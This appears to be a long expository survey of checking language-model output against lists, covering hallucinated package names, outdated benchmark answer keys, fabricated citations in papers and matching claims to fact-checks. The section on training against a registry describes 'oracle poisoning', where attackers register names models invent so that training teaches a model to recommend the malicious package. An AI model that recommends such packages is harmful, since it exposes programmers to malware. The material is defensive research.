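On 30 April 2026 he accidentally published a list of the names that all five models had invented, which let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. By 7 November somebody had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. In the main comparison, which matched names by frequency and length, the counts were 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The test was too small to show that publication is safe, because it could reliably detect only a rise from 1%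 to at least about 10.5%.

Churilov's count of 25 leaves out names that attackers had registered before the models produced them, including at least 23 that had once hosted malware. npm had put placeholders under 13 of these names. A lookup finds the placeholder and accepts the name, although the package is useless to the programmer.

Raj and Sahu report a much higher share of registered names. They gave 300 Python requests, 105 of them adversarial, to Llama 3.1 8B and passed its failures to a larger Llama model. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinated, but PyPI had a package under the name in 90 of those cases. They conclude that about half of the hallucinated recommendations were already on PyPI as squats or low-quality lookalikes, which a simple existence check would have accepted.

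The evidence for this is weak. The 90 flags came from a classifier that relies mainly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub, and nobody showed that the packages were malicious. Of the 90 flags, 54 fall on six names that Raj and Sahu themselves pair with a well-known project. The most frequent name, with 36 flags, is PIL, which programs use to import the image library Pillow. Since their detector reads import lines, many of these flags probably fell on correct code. Installing a package under one of those names could still be a mistake, but the model had not invented the name.

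Hillah and colleagues used package age, number of releases and missing author details to look for suspicious packages that an existence check accepts. Across 1,734 code samples from six models, this added ten flags, all for two packages. The system estimated only about a 0.30 probability that each was a problem, and the researchers stress that both may be legitimate young projects. Signals like these can justify human review but are too weak for blocking packages automatically.

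An invented name can also match a real package by chance. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package with that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. An existence check would accept the name even with an up-to-date list.

### Training a model on a registry that attackers can edit

Registration does more damage when developers use the registry to train a model. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method that teaches a model to stop inventing packages. The model writes code and lists the packages that the code needs. A program then looks up each name in a PyPI snapshot, which serves as the oracle, the source that decides which answers count as correct. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

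total loss = 1.00 × loss on valid names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other text

Minimizing the term for valid names makes them more likely, and minimizing the term for invented names makes them less likely. The last term keeps the rest of the model's output close to what it was. During training, the model rewords the prompts so that it does not just memorize which names to avoid for each wording. On 40 prompts held back from training, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 27.8% to 6.1% for a 16-billion-parameter one.

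If an attacker registers an invented name before the developers take their snapshot, the lookup labels it valid. The training objective then raises the name's probability instead of lowering it, and the model learns to recommend the attacker's package. The researchers call this oracle poisoning. Nothing in the training process reveals the attack, because a malicious registration looks the same as a legitimate one. The measured hallucination rate would even fall if the developers used the same list to measure it.

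Oracle poisoning is harder to undo than a bad entry in a filter. When PyPI deletes a malicious package, a filter such as PackMonitor blocks the name as soon as someone updates its list, but a trained model stays biased toward the name until someone retrains it.

Few labels would flip at the registration rate Churilov measured. But attackers would first choose the names that models repeat most, and those names also come up often in training.

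The researchers propose training only on a snapshot audited for such registrations. A snapshot that predates the model's release would also help, because it cannot contain names that attackers registered after studying that model's answers. It could still contain names that attackers had collected from earlier models.

### How much an old snapshot misses

The PyPI list that Liu and colleagues used for PackMonitor had 706,618 names. Churilov puts PyPI at about 857,000 names in July 2026. These two counts give a minimum for what the snapshot lacked by then. If S is the set of names in the snapshot and L the set in the later list, then:

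share of L missing from S ≥ (|L| − |S|) / |L| = (857,000 − 706,618) / 857,000 ≈ 17.5%

The snapshot therefore lacks at least 17% of the names in the later list. The true share is higher if PyPI deleted any packages in between, because for each deleted name, the later list must contain one more new name to reach the same total. For example, if 5% of the snapshot's names had disappeared, the snapshot would lack about 186,000 names, or 22% of the later list.

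This is a share of names, and it does not measure how often the snapshot would reject a package that someone needs. Programmers repeatedly install a small number of popular packages, and most of those are years old. Judging by Churilov's counts and rates, the five models mentioned packages roughly 144,000 times. Real packages missing from the old lists account for 299 of those mentions, or about 0.2%. Coverage can therefore fall a long way while the checker still accepts almost every true claim that models make.

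Part of the reason is that models also have a cutoff. A model that learned about packages from data collected in 2025 will seldom name one from 2026, so a list from 2025 rejects few of its correct suggestions. The list would wrongly reject more suggestions from a newer model, or from a coding agent that reads about new packages on the web. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on Python also invented more package names when the question concerned topics or packages that had become popular within the past year.

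### Benchmarks with outdated answers

A factual benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, whose entries researchers call gold answers. Grading against the key is a closed-world check because any answer that doesn't match the key counts as wrong. If the key is out of date, a model can lose points for a correct answer. For example, SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, but India has since overtaken it.

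Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this for five widely used benchmarks and eight models. They first used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. An automated search of Wikipedia and the web in July 2025 then found a current answer to each question. Finally, they compared the current answer, the gold answer and the tested model's answer.

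They report that 24% to 64% of the gold answers to time-sensitive questions were outdated. Depending on the model and benchmark, on 8% to 24% of these questions the model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because it didn't match the key. The last column of the table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini's current answers that were marked wrong, calculated by dividing this rate by the share of questions on which it gave the current answer.

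| Benchmark and year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Gold answer outdated (of time-sensitive) | GPT-4o-mini current but marked wrong (of time-sensitive) | Share of GPT-4o-mini's current answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 11,313 | 2% | 37% | 20% | 38% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 3,270 | 14% | 64% (doubtful) | 17% | 22% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 7,830 | 10% | 24% (doubtful) | 24% | 65% |
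| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 817 | 20% | 37% | 23% | 45% |
| SelfAware, 2023 | 2,475 | 11% | 28% | 22% | 55% |

The figure of 64% for BoolQ contradicts the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer, as found on the web, to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. These answers differed from the key on 17.1% of the questions and matched it on 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the gold answers can be outdated. The reported outdated shares for BoolQ and Natural Questions, 63.78% and 24.19%, are also identical to the accuracy the paper gives for another model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the same benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The outdated shares for the other three benchmarks range from 28% to 37%.

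Even these shares may be too high, because a wrong search result can make a correct gold answer look outdated. Human reviewers checked 105 of the search results and judged about 90% to be accurate. The comparison also can't distinguish answers that have become outdated from those that were wrong from the start.

The effect on a model's total score is much smaller, because most questions are not time-sensitive. GPT-4o-mini's wrongly rejected answers make up about 0.4% of all questions in TriviaQA and 4.5% in TruthfulQA. An old key also gives credit for outdated answers, which offsets part of the loss. Jiang and colleagues measure the balance with a "temporal alignment gap":

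gap = share of answers that match the present − share that match the key

The gap is the share of answers that are current but rejected by the key, minus the share that are outdated but accepted. A gap of zero can mean that the key is accurate or that two large errors cancel out. The gap was positive in 70% of cases, so old keys lowered a model's score more often than they raised it. They lowered scores most for the models with the most up-to-date knowledge, which can distort a ranking.

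Each question in BoolQ comes with a passage of text, and outdated passages can hide the fact that the answer key is outdated too. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, its answers matched the key more often, by 12.2 points, because the model followed the old text and got credit for outdated answers.

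### Facts that are new, changed or withdrawn

An old list causes different errors depending on what has happened since someone made it:

| Since the list was made | Error | Package example | Answer-key example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact has appeared | False rejection | A programmer publishes a package | India becomes one of the countries that have landed a spacecraft on the Moon |
| A fact has changed | False rejection of the new version and false acceptance of the old one | A project moves to a new package name | India overtakes China in population |
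| A fact no longer holds | False acceptance | PyPI removes a package | Astronomers stop counting Pluto as a planet |

Package lists go out of date mostly because new packages are added, and answer keys mostly because correct answers change. A list of names also can't reveal some changes, such as an attacker taking over a legitimate package, because the name stays the same and every lookup still succeeds.

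The most obvious remedy is to update the list on a schedule. Spracklen and colleagues put PyPI at 573,000 packages in their 2024 study, so its growth to about 857,000 implies a net gain of very roughly 350 names a day. At that pace, a list lacks about 0.3% of current names after a week, 1.2% after a month and 15% after a year. Weekly updates are enough for most purposes, and daily ones add little except for users of brand-new packages. But frequent updates also let in malicious registrations sooner. A developer could accept only packages at least 90 days old, which would exclude around 4% of names and give the registries time to find malware, though an attacker could still wait out the 90 days.

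Refreshing an answer key takes more work because someone has to research each answer. But only about 1,900 of the 25,700 questions in the five benchmarks are time-sensitive, so a team could review just those. Scores from before and after a refresh are comparable only if the team regrades the old outputs with the new key.

Time stamps take less work, and they prevent a different problem, which is that a true claim can later become false. "This package does not exist" may become false if someone registers the name, but "this name was not on PyPI on 4 March 2026" will stay true. Djire and colleagues used lists from that date. Adding a date to a question also fixes its answer, as in "Which country had the most people in 2020?", but it changes what the benchmark measures, because most users ask about the present. The date has to be that of the facts, not of publication. SelfAware, for example,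 appeared in 2023 but draws on datasets from as early as 2016.

Each entry can have an expiry date, after which the checker returns "unknown" until someone confirms or replaces the entry. The name of a country's president could expire at the next inauguration, and a population ranking after a year, while a date of birth would never expire. Expiry dates limit the damage from changed and withdrawn facts but lead to more abstentions, and they work best for facts that change on a schedule. They don't help with new facts, which have no entry to expire. For those, the list as a whole needs an expiry date, after which the checker returns "unknown" instead of "false" for a missing name.

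## Checking references against scholarly indexes

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no publication. In November, İlter published a corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). It reports a new audit of the same papers, which found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, a rate of 0.14%. Of the 939 citations that the first version had labeled as phantoms, 652 led to the work cited, and none of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications.

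Most of the error arose before any database lookup, when a program extracted the citations from PDF files.

A failed search in a scholarly index is weaker evidence of fabrication than a failed lookup in a package registry. An index such as Crossref or OpenAlex records an article only after a publisher has issued it, and theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing from every index.

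### How the first audit produced 939 phantoms

All 50 papers are preprints from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. The first version converted each PDF to text, picked out the citations and tried to resolve their DOIs (digital object identifiers), the permanent codes that publishers register for articles.

Converting a PDF often deletes spaces, so a DOI followed by the word "URL" could become joined to it. The program's search pattern allowed letters, dots and slashes after a valid DOI, so the program submitted the DOI and the attached text as one identifier, which did not resolve. Of the 154 citations that the first version marked as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI in this way and 33 had a DOI that was missing its end.

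İlter traced every phantom back to the bibliography it came from:

| Label in the first version | Citations | Led to the cited work | Another entry in the bibliography | No matching entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 737 | 518 | 53 | 166 |
| Broken link | 154 | 121 | 13 | 20 |
| Ghost | 48 | 13 | 13 | 22 |
| Total | 939 | 652 | 79 | 208 |

The 208 phantoms in the last column were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the program misidentified as citations. The 79 in the column before it included real works with a wrong identifier, web pages, and 37 references that İlter reviewed by hand without finding a fabrication.

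The first version described the 737 syntax errors as parsing failures but still counted them toward the 17.0%. A reader asked how the headline figure related to that breakdown, which led İlter to re-examine the data.

The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contained 3,079 references, a third of the total, including nine of the 13 fabricated ones. The first audit therefore never checked most of the fabrications, while flagging hundreds of real works as fabricated.

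### Keeping "not found" apart from "not checked"

The second audit works as follows:

1. It reads each bibliography from the authors' LaTeX files, the source text from which they produced the PDF.
2. If a reference has a DOI, the program resolves it and compares the registered title with the cited one.
3. If it has an arXiv identifier, the program compares the cited title with the preprint's first and latest titles, since authors sometimes rename a paper.
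4. If neither identifier confirms the reference, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex.
5. It classifies the reference by the best title match.

Title matching relies on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The usual score is:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

İlter counts a title similarity of 85% or more as a match and 50% to 85% as a partial match. Different works can score as a match. "A survey of language models in finance" and "A survey of language models in science" differ by four substitutions in 38 characters, which gives a similarity of 89%. İlter therefore also requires every substantive word of the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, a test that "finance" and "science" would fail.

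| Outcome | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or a title search confirms the work | 8,645 |
| Partial match | The best title is 50% to 85% similar | 277 |
| Grey literature | Web page, software, dataset or similar | 261 |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but its identifier fails or belongs to another work | 41 |
| Not found | Every lookup finished and no title reached 50% | 37 |
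| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads elsewhere and no search finds the title | 12 |
| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text | 8 |

The label "not checked" serves the same purpose as "unknown" in Churilov's registry check. Excluding the 8 unchecked references and the 261 web pages and similar items leaves 9,012 checkable references.

İlter then reviewed the 326 partial matches, missing titles and mismatches by hand, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts. Of the 326, 208 were real works, including 19 that the indexes lacked. Another 79 were blog posts, model descriptions and other grey literature that the program had failed to recognize, and 18 were real works with damaged entries. Four had altered details, four remained unresolved and 13 were fabricated.

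A program that reported every "not found" and "identifier mismatch" result as a fabrication would have flagged 49 references, five of which were fabricated. It would have missed the other eight fabrications because their titles were similar enough to real ones to count as partial matches.

The rate of 0.14% has a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the calculation treats references as independent. Eleven of the 13 fabrications come from two papers, so the real uncertainty is greater. Nobody checked İlter's verdicts independently, and 280 of the 326 rest on the automatically found record and İlter's own knowledge of the literature.

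### References assembled from real parts

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabrications chimeric references. Each combines plausible elements, some from real publications, to describe a publication that does not exist. One cites a long paper called "ContrastiveMix", on understanding spoken language, by Lin, Chen and Liu at the 2024 NAACL conference. The real ContrastiveMix paper at that conference was a short paper on information retrieval by Do, Lee and Hwang. Another reference lists an article from *Nature Machine Intelligence* under the journal *Patterns*, with a different title and with the authors Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen named as Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen.

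Such references are hard to tell apart from real ones with a wrong detail. The article as described does not exist, but a reader who searches for it may find a similar one and assume that the citation contains a small mistake.

Two of the nine references gave the correct arXiv identifier for the work they misdescribe. One cites the real preprint Self-Refine but invents the authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A checker that only tests whether the identifier resolves would confirm this reference. İlter's program also compared the titles, so both cases reached manual review.

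As a possible remedy, İlter compared author lists for the 326 references under review. The comparison flagged 67 references, but only four were fabricated, and only two of those were chimeric. It missed seven other chimeric references. In five of them, the title had changed so much that the search could not find the real work, so the program had no correct author list to compare. The other two kept enough of the real authors to look like the same paper under a different title.

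İlter's automatic step never compared authors, so a reference with a genuine title and invented authors would have counted as verified without anyone looking at it. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, show that such references exist. They checked 113,588 references from computing education papers and flagged 464 whose titles either matched a real publication with different authors or could not be found in an index. Manual searches confirmed 30 of these as hallucinated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, and one of these had the correct DOI. İlter's 0.14% may therefore leave out a common kind of fabrication.

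These mistakes don't prove that a language model wrote the references, since a faulty reference manager or an author working from memory could produce some of them. But in the worst paper İlter checked, the same two invented co-authors appear on two different entries, and another entry names its author as "The AI Guy". İlter considers separate human mistakes a less plausible explanation for clusters of errors like this.

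### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic.

| Checker | Problematic, flagged | Problematic, missed | Real, accepted | Real, flagged | Share of problematic caught | Share of real flagged |
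|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 55% | 28% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 97% | 51% |

The last column shows the false rejection rate, which ranges from 28% for HalluCiteChecker to 75% for HalRef. HalluCiteChecker also missed nearly half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags did not help identify problematic references on this test. It is designed for PDFs in the two-column format of one group of conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

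Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to bad extraction from PDFs, formatting problems, gaps in the databases and limits on automated queries. The scoring rules can add more. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes how the tool of that name works. It asks Crossref for three candidates and scores the best one. If the title is more than 80% similar but the authors are less than 90% similar, the score is:

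confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

A reference with a perfect title match and half of its authors matched therefore scores 75. If the tool finds any discrepancy or the best score is under 70, it also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the three author lists. In the published pseudocode, an author counts as potentially fabricated unless all three databases list that person. A real author would fail this test if one database omitted them or spelled their name differently. Each suspected fake author then lowers the reference's score by another 10 to 20 points.

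### What a flag is worth when fabrications are rare

In Badalova and Mayr's test, 31 of CheckIfExist's 65 flags (48%) were correct. That percentage depends on how common problematic references are in the sample, and nearly a third of the references in this one were problematic. In İlter's corpus, by comparison, only one reference in about 690 was fabricated.

The earlier formula for the share of correct rejections combines the two. With 0.14% of references fabricated, a catch rate of 94% and a false rejection rate of 48%:

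share of flags that are right = (0.0014 × 0.94) / (0.0014 × 0.94 + 0.9986 × 0.48) ≈ 0.3%

On İlter's 9,012 references, CheckIfExist would catch about 12 of the 13 fabrications but also wrongly flag about 4,300 real references. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in every 740 real references.

The calculation combines two samples that differ in several ways. The 33 problematic references include wrong venues, faulty DOIs and errors in publication status, so the 94% catch rate is not for fabrications alone. İlter's papers come from one field and have clean source files, while the checkers also had to read PDFs. The sample of 71 real references is small, but the result does not depend on the exact rate. Even at 37%, about the lower end of a 95% interval for 34 out of 71, fewer than 0.4% of flags would be correct.

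A fairer comparison might include every kind of faulty reference in İlter's corpus. The 13 fabrications, 41 metadata errors and four altered entries add up to 58, or 0.64% of the corpus. About 1.3% of CheckIfExist's flags would then be correct.

The false rejection rate can be far below 50%. İlter's program wrongly put about 0.5% of the real references (44) in its two categories for suspected fabrications. Reading the source files, setting web pages aside and tolerating small differences eliminated most false flags. About one in ten of the remaining flags was correct, but the trade-off was that the program missed eight of the 13 fabrications.

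Counting the flagged references in each paper also helps. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three large conferences on language processing. Their program read about 740,000 references, selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and flagged any whose title was less than 90% similar to every title in the databases. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping when they had confirmed that one was hallucinated or cleared them all.

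| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 | 82% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Of the papers with four flags, 61% contained a hallucinated reference. If each flag had an independent 5% chance of being right, the share would have been about 20%. It was higher because invented references cluster in the same papers, while errors from reading a PDF rarely repeat within a paper.

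An editor with little time could review only the 77 papers with four or more flags. Of these, 59 have a confirmed case, but the editor would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers.

The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and 154 of the 2025 papers were from EMNLP, the last conference in the series. Sakai and colleagues treat these counts as a minimum because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

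### Measuring the excess over earlier years

A researcher who wants to know how common invented references are doesn't have to decide which ones are invented. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compare the share of references that match nothing now with the share that matched nothing before chatbots became popular. In simplified form:

invented share in a given month = unmatched share in that month − unmatched share before 2023

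Suppose that 1.0% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% failed in August 2025. Damaged titles and unindexed works account for the 2021 failures. If these problems were equally common in 2025, the additional 0.4% of references are fabricated. Subtracting the 2021 rate removes false rejections from the estimate, but it does not identify which references are fabricated.

The data cover 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A first search by title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% of references unmatched. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Trying to read the titles a second time cut it to 1.54%. The researchers then looked up the remaining titles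 in Google Scholar.

The unmatched share was roughly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers extended the August trends to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

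Even at SSRN's rate, only about 4% of flags from a checker as error-prone as CheckIfExist would be right.

The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else raised the unmatched share. Authors may, for instance, cite more model descriptions and blog posts than in 2021. The language model was meant to remove such items, but İlter's rules for recognizing them missed 79 in a much smaller corpus. Conversely, the method counts only invented titles, so it misses real titles with false authors, as İlter's automatic step did.

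Zhao's arXiv rate is nearly three times İlter's, although İlter's papers are slightly more recent and come from a field that uses language models heavily. İlter counted only references that could be shown to be fabricated, which may explain some of the gap. Some of it may also be chance, because İlter had just 50 papers and most of the fabricated references were in two of them.

The two audits may be consistent about how invented references are distributed, although İlter finds most cases in two papers and Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few bad papers cause the problem. Only about 2% of the references in those two papers are fabricated, so Zhao and colleagues would place both in their group of lightly affected papers, where they found nearly all of the growth on arXiv. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share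 with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

### An audit that starts from identifiers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues audited biomedical papers for fabricated references and published their results in a letter in *The Lancet*. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

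CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a program that checked references using their PubMed identifiers, the numbers that the US biomedical index PubMed gives to articles. The program retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two differed and the reference was still flagged after several filters, the program searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. A work found in any of them counted as a reference error, meaning a real article with the wrong identifier, and the rest counted as fabricated.

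The audit checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. CIDRAP puts the system's precision at 91%. If this applies to the final list, about 360 of the flags were wrong, or roughly four per million references checked. Requiring two independent failures, a mismatched identifier and a title missing from four databases, makes the flags reliable even though fabrications are extremely rare.

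The same requirement hides many fabrications. HealthDay (2026) reports that the program kept only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. An invented article has no PubMed identifier, so it could enter the audit only if its reference carried a false identifier or another article's. Practical Neurology lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations and adds that the team estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabrications that the system caught.

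Both large audits cover PubMed Central, so their rates can be compared there. Papers in the Lancet audit had an average of about 39 references with an identifier. One paper in 458 had fabricated references, with an average of about 1.4 each, so roughly 0.008% of the references checked in 2025 were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August 2025, more than 30 times as much. The Lancet audit excluded references without an identifier, which probably explains much of the gap. Any growth in ordinary unmatched references would also widen the gap by raising Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

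| Audit | Material | What counts as invented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 arXiv surveys | Confirmed by hand | 0.14% of references |
| Denny and colleagues | 113,588 references in computing education papers, 2021 to 2026 | Confirmed by hand, false authors included | 30 references, or 0.03% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers, 2024 and 2025 | Confirmed by hand | 295 papers, or 1.7% |
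| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four collections | Excess of unmatched titles | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million biomedical references with an identifier | Identifier mismatched and title missing everywhere | 4,046 references, or 0.004% |

The percentages differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because the teams study different fields and years and partly because each counts something different. All five find that invented references are rare, and the four that compare years find a sharp rise.

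### Invented works inside the indexes

Invented references can end up in scholarly indexes without anyone intending it, unlike invented package names that are deliberately added to registries. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, so a fabricated reference in one published paper can appear in a later author's search results.

Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. They could not find the paper or anything similar by its listed authors, yet two published papers cite it. An author who copied the entry would have cited a nonexistent work without using a language model.

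Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed the same title cited in several papers. This rule avoids rejecting real but obscure works, but it also accepts any fabricated reference that enough authors have copied. Zhao and colleagues report a steep increase since 2024 in entries that exist only as citations and lead to no real publication.

Real works can have faulty records as well. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author names didn't match the publisher's database, and the most common cause was an error in the database's copy of the reference. In 229 cases, the printed PDF was correct but the stored text was wrong. For example, the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar". A checker that used the stored text would wrongly attribute the publisher's error to the citing author.

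### Penalties and the people who decide on them

Ordinary review stops few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check bibliographies. When bioRxiv preprints containing invented references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references remained. Conferences and preprint servers have responded with automated checks and penalties.

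The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) announced the best-documented case. During final checks for its 2026 conference, the organizers found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers and rejected them all. According to ACL, an automated system flagged the citations, and the program chairs and senior area chairs, who select the papers, then reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the work did not exist. ACL's executive later decided that the authors must resubmit through the normal process.

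That manual step matters a great deal, given the error rates measured for similar papers. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but the researchers could not confirm any hallucinated references in 2,655 of them. Automatic rejection would have excluded nine such papers for each one with a confirmed case.

EMNLP 2026 divides the work in a similar way. The detection company GPTZero runs its software on every reference in every submission, and senior program committee members check the references it flags. They may then reject the paper, and its authors may lose the right to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

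Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from a database in good faith. They prefer tools that warn authors before submission, and corrections afterwards. The ACL organizers reject papers with false references, whether a person or a model wrote them, because they hold authors responsible for confirming that every source exists. Sakai and colleagues concede that a copied false entry shows the author never opened the cited work, so the two sides disagree mainly about how serious that failure is.

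arXiv's penalty falls on people as well as papers. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot. After the year, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will. Dietterich announced this in a thread on the social network X and not on a formal arXiv page, as the librarian Tay points out.

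CERN Courier (2026) reports that a detection algorithm flags suspect arXiv papers and that readers can file complaints about papers already online. The Next Web adds that before arXiv bans an author, moderators must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, and that the author can appeal. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that restrictions typically end after an author has submitted three peer-reviewed papers.

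This procedure may not scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson notes that thousands of arXiv papers a year probably contain hallucinated references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer each appeal. He argues that if arXiv pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to change. A poor checker would add to the work. At CheckIfExist's measured rate, it would wrongly flag about 19 of the roughly 40 references in a typical conference paper, and a person would have to clear each one.

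Court filings also contain invented citations to judicial decisions. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a checker that two master's students built for lawyers. It extracts the case citations from a document, tests whether each case is real, and then tests whether the case supports the argument. This takes about eight minutes per document. The team tried it on 26 public filings known to contain false citations, but the announcement gives no error rates.

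A lawyer can use a citation-checking tool before filing, and a judge decides on any sanction afterwards. A judge who doubts a citation can order the lawyer to produce the cited decision. That test does not depend on what any index covers, and an editor could apply it to a suspicious reference by asking the author for a copy of the paper.

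## Matching reworded claims to fact-checked ones

Fact-checking organizations such as PolitiFact and Snopes publish articles that examine a claim and give a verdict, and their combined databases hold hundreds of thousands of claims. When a politician or a language model repeats one of these claims, the words almost always differ from the stored version, so a checker that uses such a database has to match claims by meaning. Checkers can compare package names and article titles letter by letter, because package names have a fixed spelling and authors are supposed to copy titles exactly.

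Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020), in *That is a Known Lie*, were the first to define matching reworded claims to fact-checked ones as a research task and test it. They collected 768 pairs that each link a sentence from a political debate or speech to the PolitiFact entry a fact-checker had cited for it, and 1,000 pairs that each link a tweet to a Snopes entry. In a sample of 100 PolitiFact pairs, approximate string matching could not connect 48. For example, the debate sentence "Hillary wants to give amnesty" was paired with an entry about whether Hillary Clinton wants open borders.

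Amnesty and open borders are different policies, so the verdict on one does not settle the other. Shaar and colleagues ask only for stored claims that can help verify the new one, and they let the fact-checkers decide what counts as a good match. That is suitable for a journalist who will read the article, but a program that copies the stored verdict needs a stricter rule.

### From a text to a shortlist

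A full system works in five steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Retrieve candidate entries from the database.
4. Rerank the candidates with a slower, more accurate model.
5. Judge whether a candidate settles the claim.

Splitting sentences into separate claims is necessary because most entries cover only one. In Shaar and colleagues' data, a single debate sentence, that Donald Trump supported the intervention in Libya after doing business with Gadhafi, matches two separate PolitiFact entries. But splitting can also bring in irrelevant names and evidence and so lower accuracy, as Sun, Wang and Xu (2026) warn in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*. A careless split can also drop a condition, turning "approved for adults with healthy kidneys" into "approved for adults".

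The second step, claim normalization, replaces words such as "he" and "there" with what they refer to and removes slang and typos. It matters most for speech, because speakers often spread a claim over several sentences (*The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims*, 2021). In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o normalize posts before the search. On claims unlike those in the main test data, this raised a small model's retrieval score from 0.53 to 0.58, where 1 means the right entries always come first.

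There are two common ways to retrieve candidates. BM25, a standard search formula, scores the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model instead converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

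cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

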